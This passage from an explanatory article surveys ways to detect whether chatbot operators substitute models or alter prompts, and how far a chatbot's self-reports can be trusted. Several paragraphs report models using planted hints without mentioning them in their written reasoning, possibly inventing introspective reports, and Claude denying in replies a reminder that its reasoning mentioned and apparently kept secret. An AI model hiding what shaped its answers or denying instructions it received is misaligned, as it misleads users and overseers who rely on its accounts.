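| Mei and colleagues | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with a tenth of answers replaced | 6.9% at most, on 26 honest services |

The main difficulty is that honest services use different settings. When Mei and colleagues adjusted two older tests, including Gao's, to tolerate such differences, neither ever detected a service that replaced a tenth of its answers. Their own test, with typical user settings, almost never detected an older Qwen model substituted for a newer one when the older model ran on its developer's own platform, though it usually detected the same model when another company ran it.

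Settings matter even more for chatbot apps, which add a system prompt and often a long history. Miao and colleagues ran their test on the right model with altered instructions. Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, caused false alarms for some models. When they added a persona or a long neutral text, GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time. A user who ran this test inside a long chat would probably get an alarm whether or not the operator had switched models. Miao and colleagues say that their test alone can't distinguish a different model from added tools or other changes to the service.

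Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, make the same point about resold access to well-known models. They treat a lower score as evidence of a difference, and suspect that a reseller has substituted another model only when the answers also match a specific one. Of 24 such services from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. These figures come from unofficial resellers, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic does in its own app.

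It costs less to test only whether a service has changed since yesterday. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, since a tiny change to the model will break the tie. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them: Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one. The method also detects changes to the system prompt or the hardware, so it shows when a service changed but not why.

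### Asking the chatbot

Many users ask the chatbot what happened. The reliability of its answer depends on whether the relevant information was in the model's input. A model can in principle quote a reminder it has just received, but it can't describe text that the product removed unless the input contains some mention of the removal. It also normally can't identify which server it is running on.

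Models are unreliable even about their own identity. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that open models could usually name their family and developer, but when asked for technical details such as their size, they were right less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling them they were Llama made their answers about their identity much less accurate. *RealityTest* (2026) asked models directly whether they were AI in a range of scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 acknowledged it 92% of the time, Opus 4.6 66% and Sonnet 4 52%.

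Research on whether models can observe their own internal processes is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes named the concept correctly, but the paper warns that they may also make up such reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined another experiment, in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the earliest stage of processing did as well or better, so success on that task doesn't require introspection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

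A user's experiment from 2026 shows how hard such reports are to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned an "ethics reminder" in its displayed reasoning but denied in its replies that there was one. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 lists a reminder with that name, so Claude was wrong if it meant that no such reminder exists. But Claude could have taken the name from the prompt, so the mention doesn't prove that Anthropic had sent a reminder in that chat. The reasoning also suggested that Claude was supposed to keep the reminder secret, but outsiders can't check whether that was true.

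The user acknowledged that Claude might have invented the reminder, and sensibly planned to ask about one with a made-up name as a control. If Claude had described the fake reminder just as confidently, its account of the first would have been very weak evidence. The control failed because the app had started passing such requests to Sonnet 4. Claude later agreed that the reminder was real, but this adds no evidence because it had just read the user's draft article, which said so.

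A chatbot's self-report is most useful as a lead. If the chatbot mentions a summary or a reminder, the user can look for it in a data export or the operator's documentation.

### What operators publish

Anthropic's published system prompts are useful for working out when a change happened. Willison keeps them in a public archive that highlights the differences between versions. In September 2026, the archive showed that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a new instruction to keep replies "focused, brief, and concise". That instruction would be a likely explanation if a user's chatbot became terse after a switch to that model.

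The published prompts are much less useful for ruling a cause out. Anthropic says on its index page that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions it doesn't publish. A user who finds no relevant instruction in the published prompt can't conclude that the chat had none. Anthropic also says its updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which is one reason a conversation replayed through the API can differ from the original in the app.

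Willison found that the prompt for Fable 5 covered when Claude could end an abusive conversation, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned this ability. Fable 5.1 could still describe rules for using it. According to the model's output, these rules came from separate blocks of text that the app adds for features such as memory, web search and past chats. The details are uncertain because this is another self-report, but Anthropic's notice supports the general point that the published text is incomplete.

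Companies differ in what they disclose. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API could return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Google's cloud service for the top five, while Anthropic's API returned none. These probabilities make it much easier to detect when a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to monitor 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies contacted for the study, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details. Together AI lists its model replacements in its changelog.

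None of this proves which model wrote a particular reply. Cai and colleagues suggest that operators could run models in a sealed part of the hardware that certifies what it is running. That could settle disputes about whether the model was switched, but a certificate for the model alone wouldn't show whether the product had cut part of the conversation or added a reminder to it.
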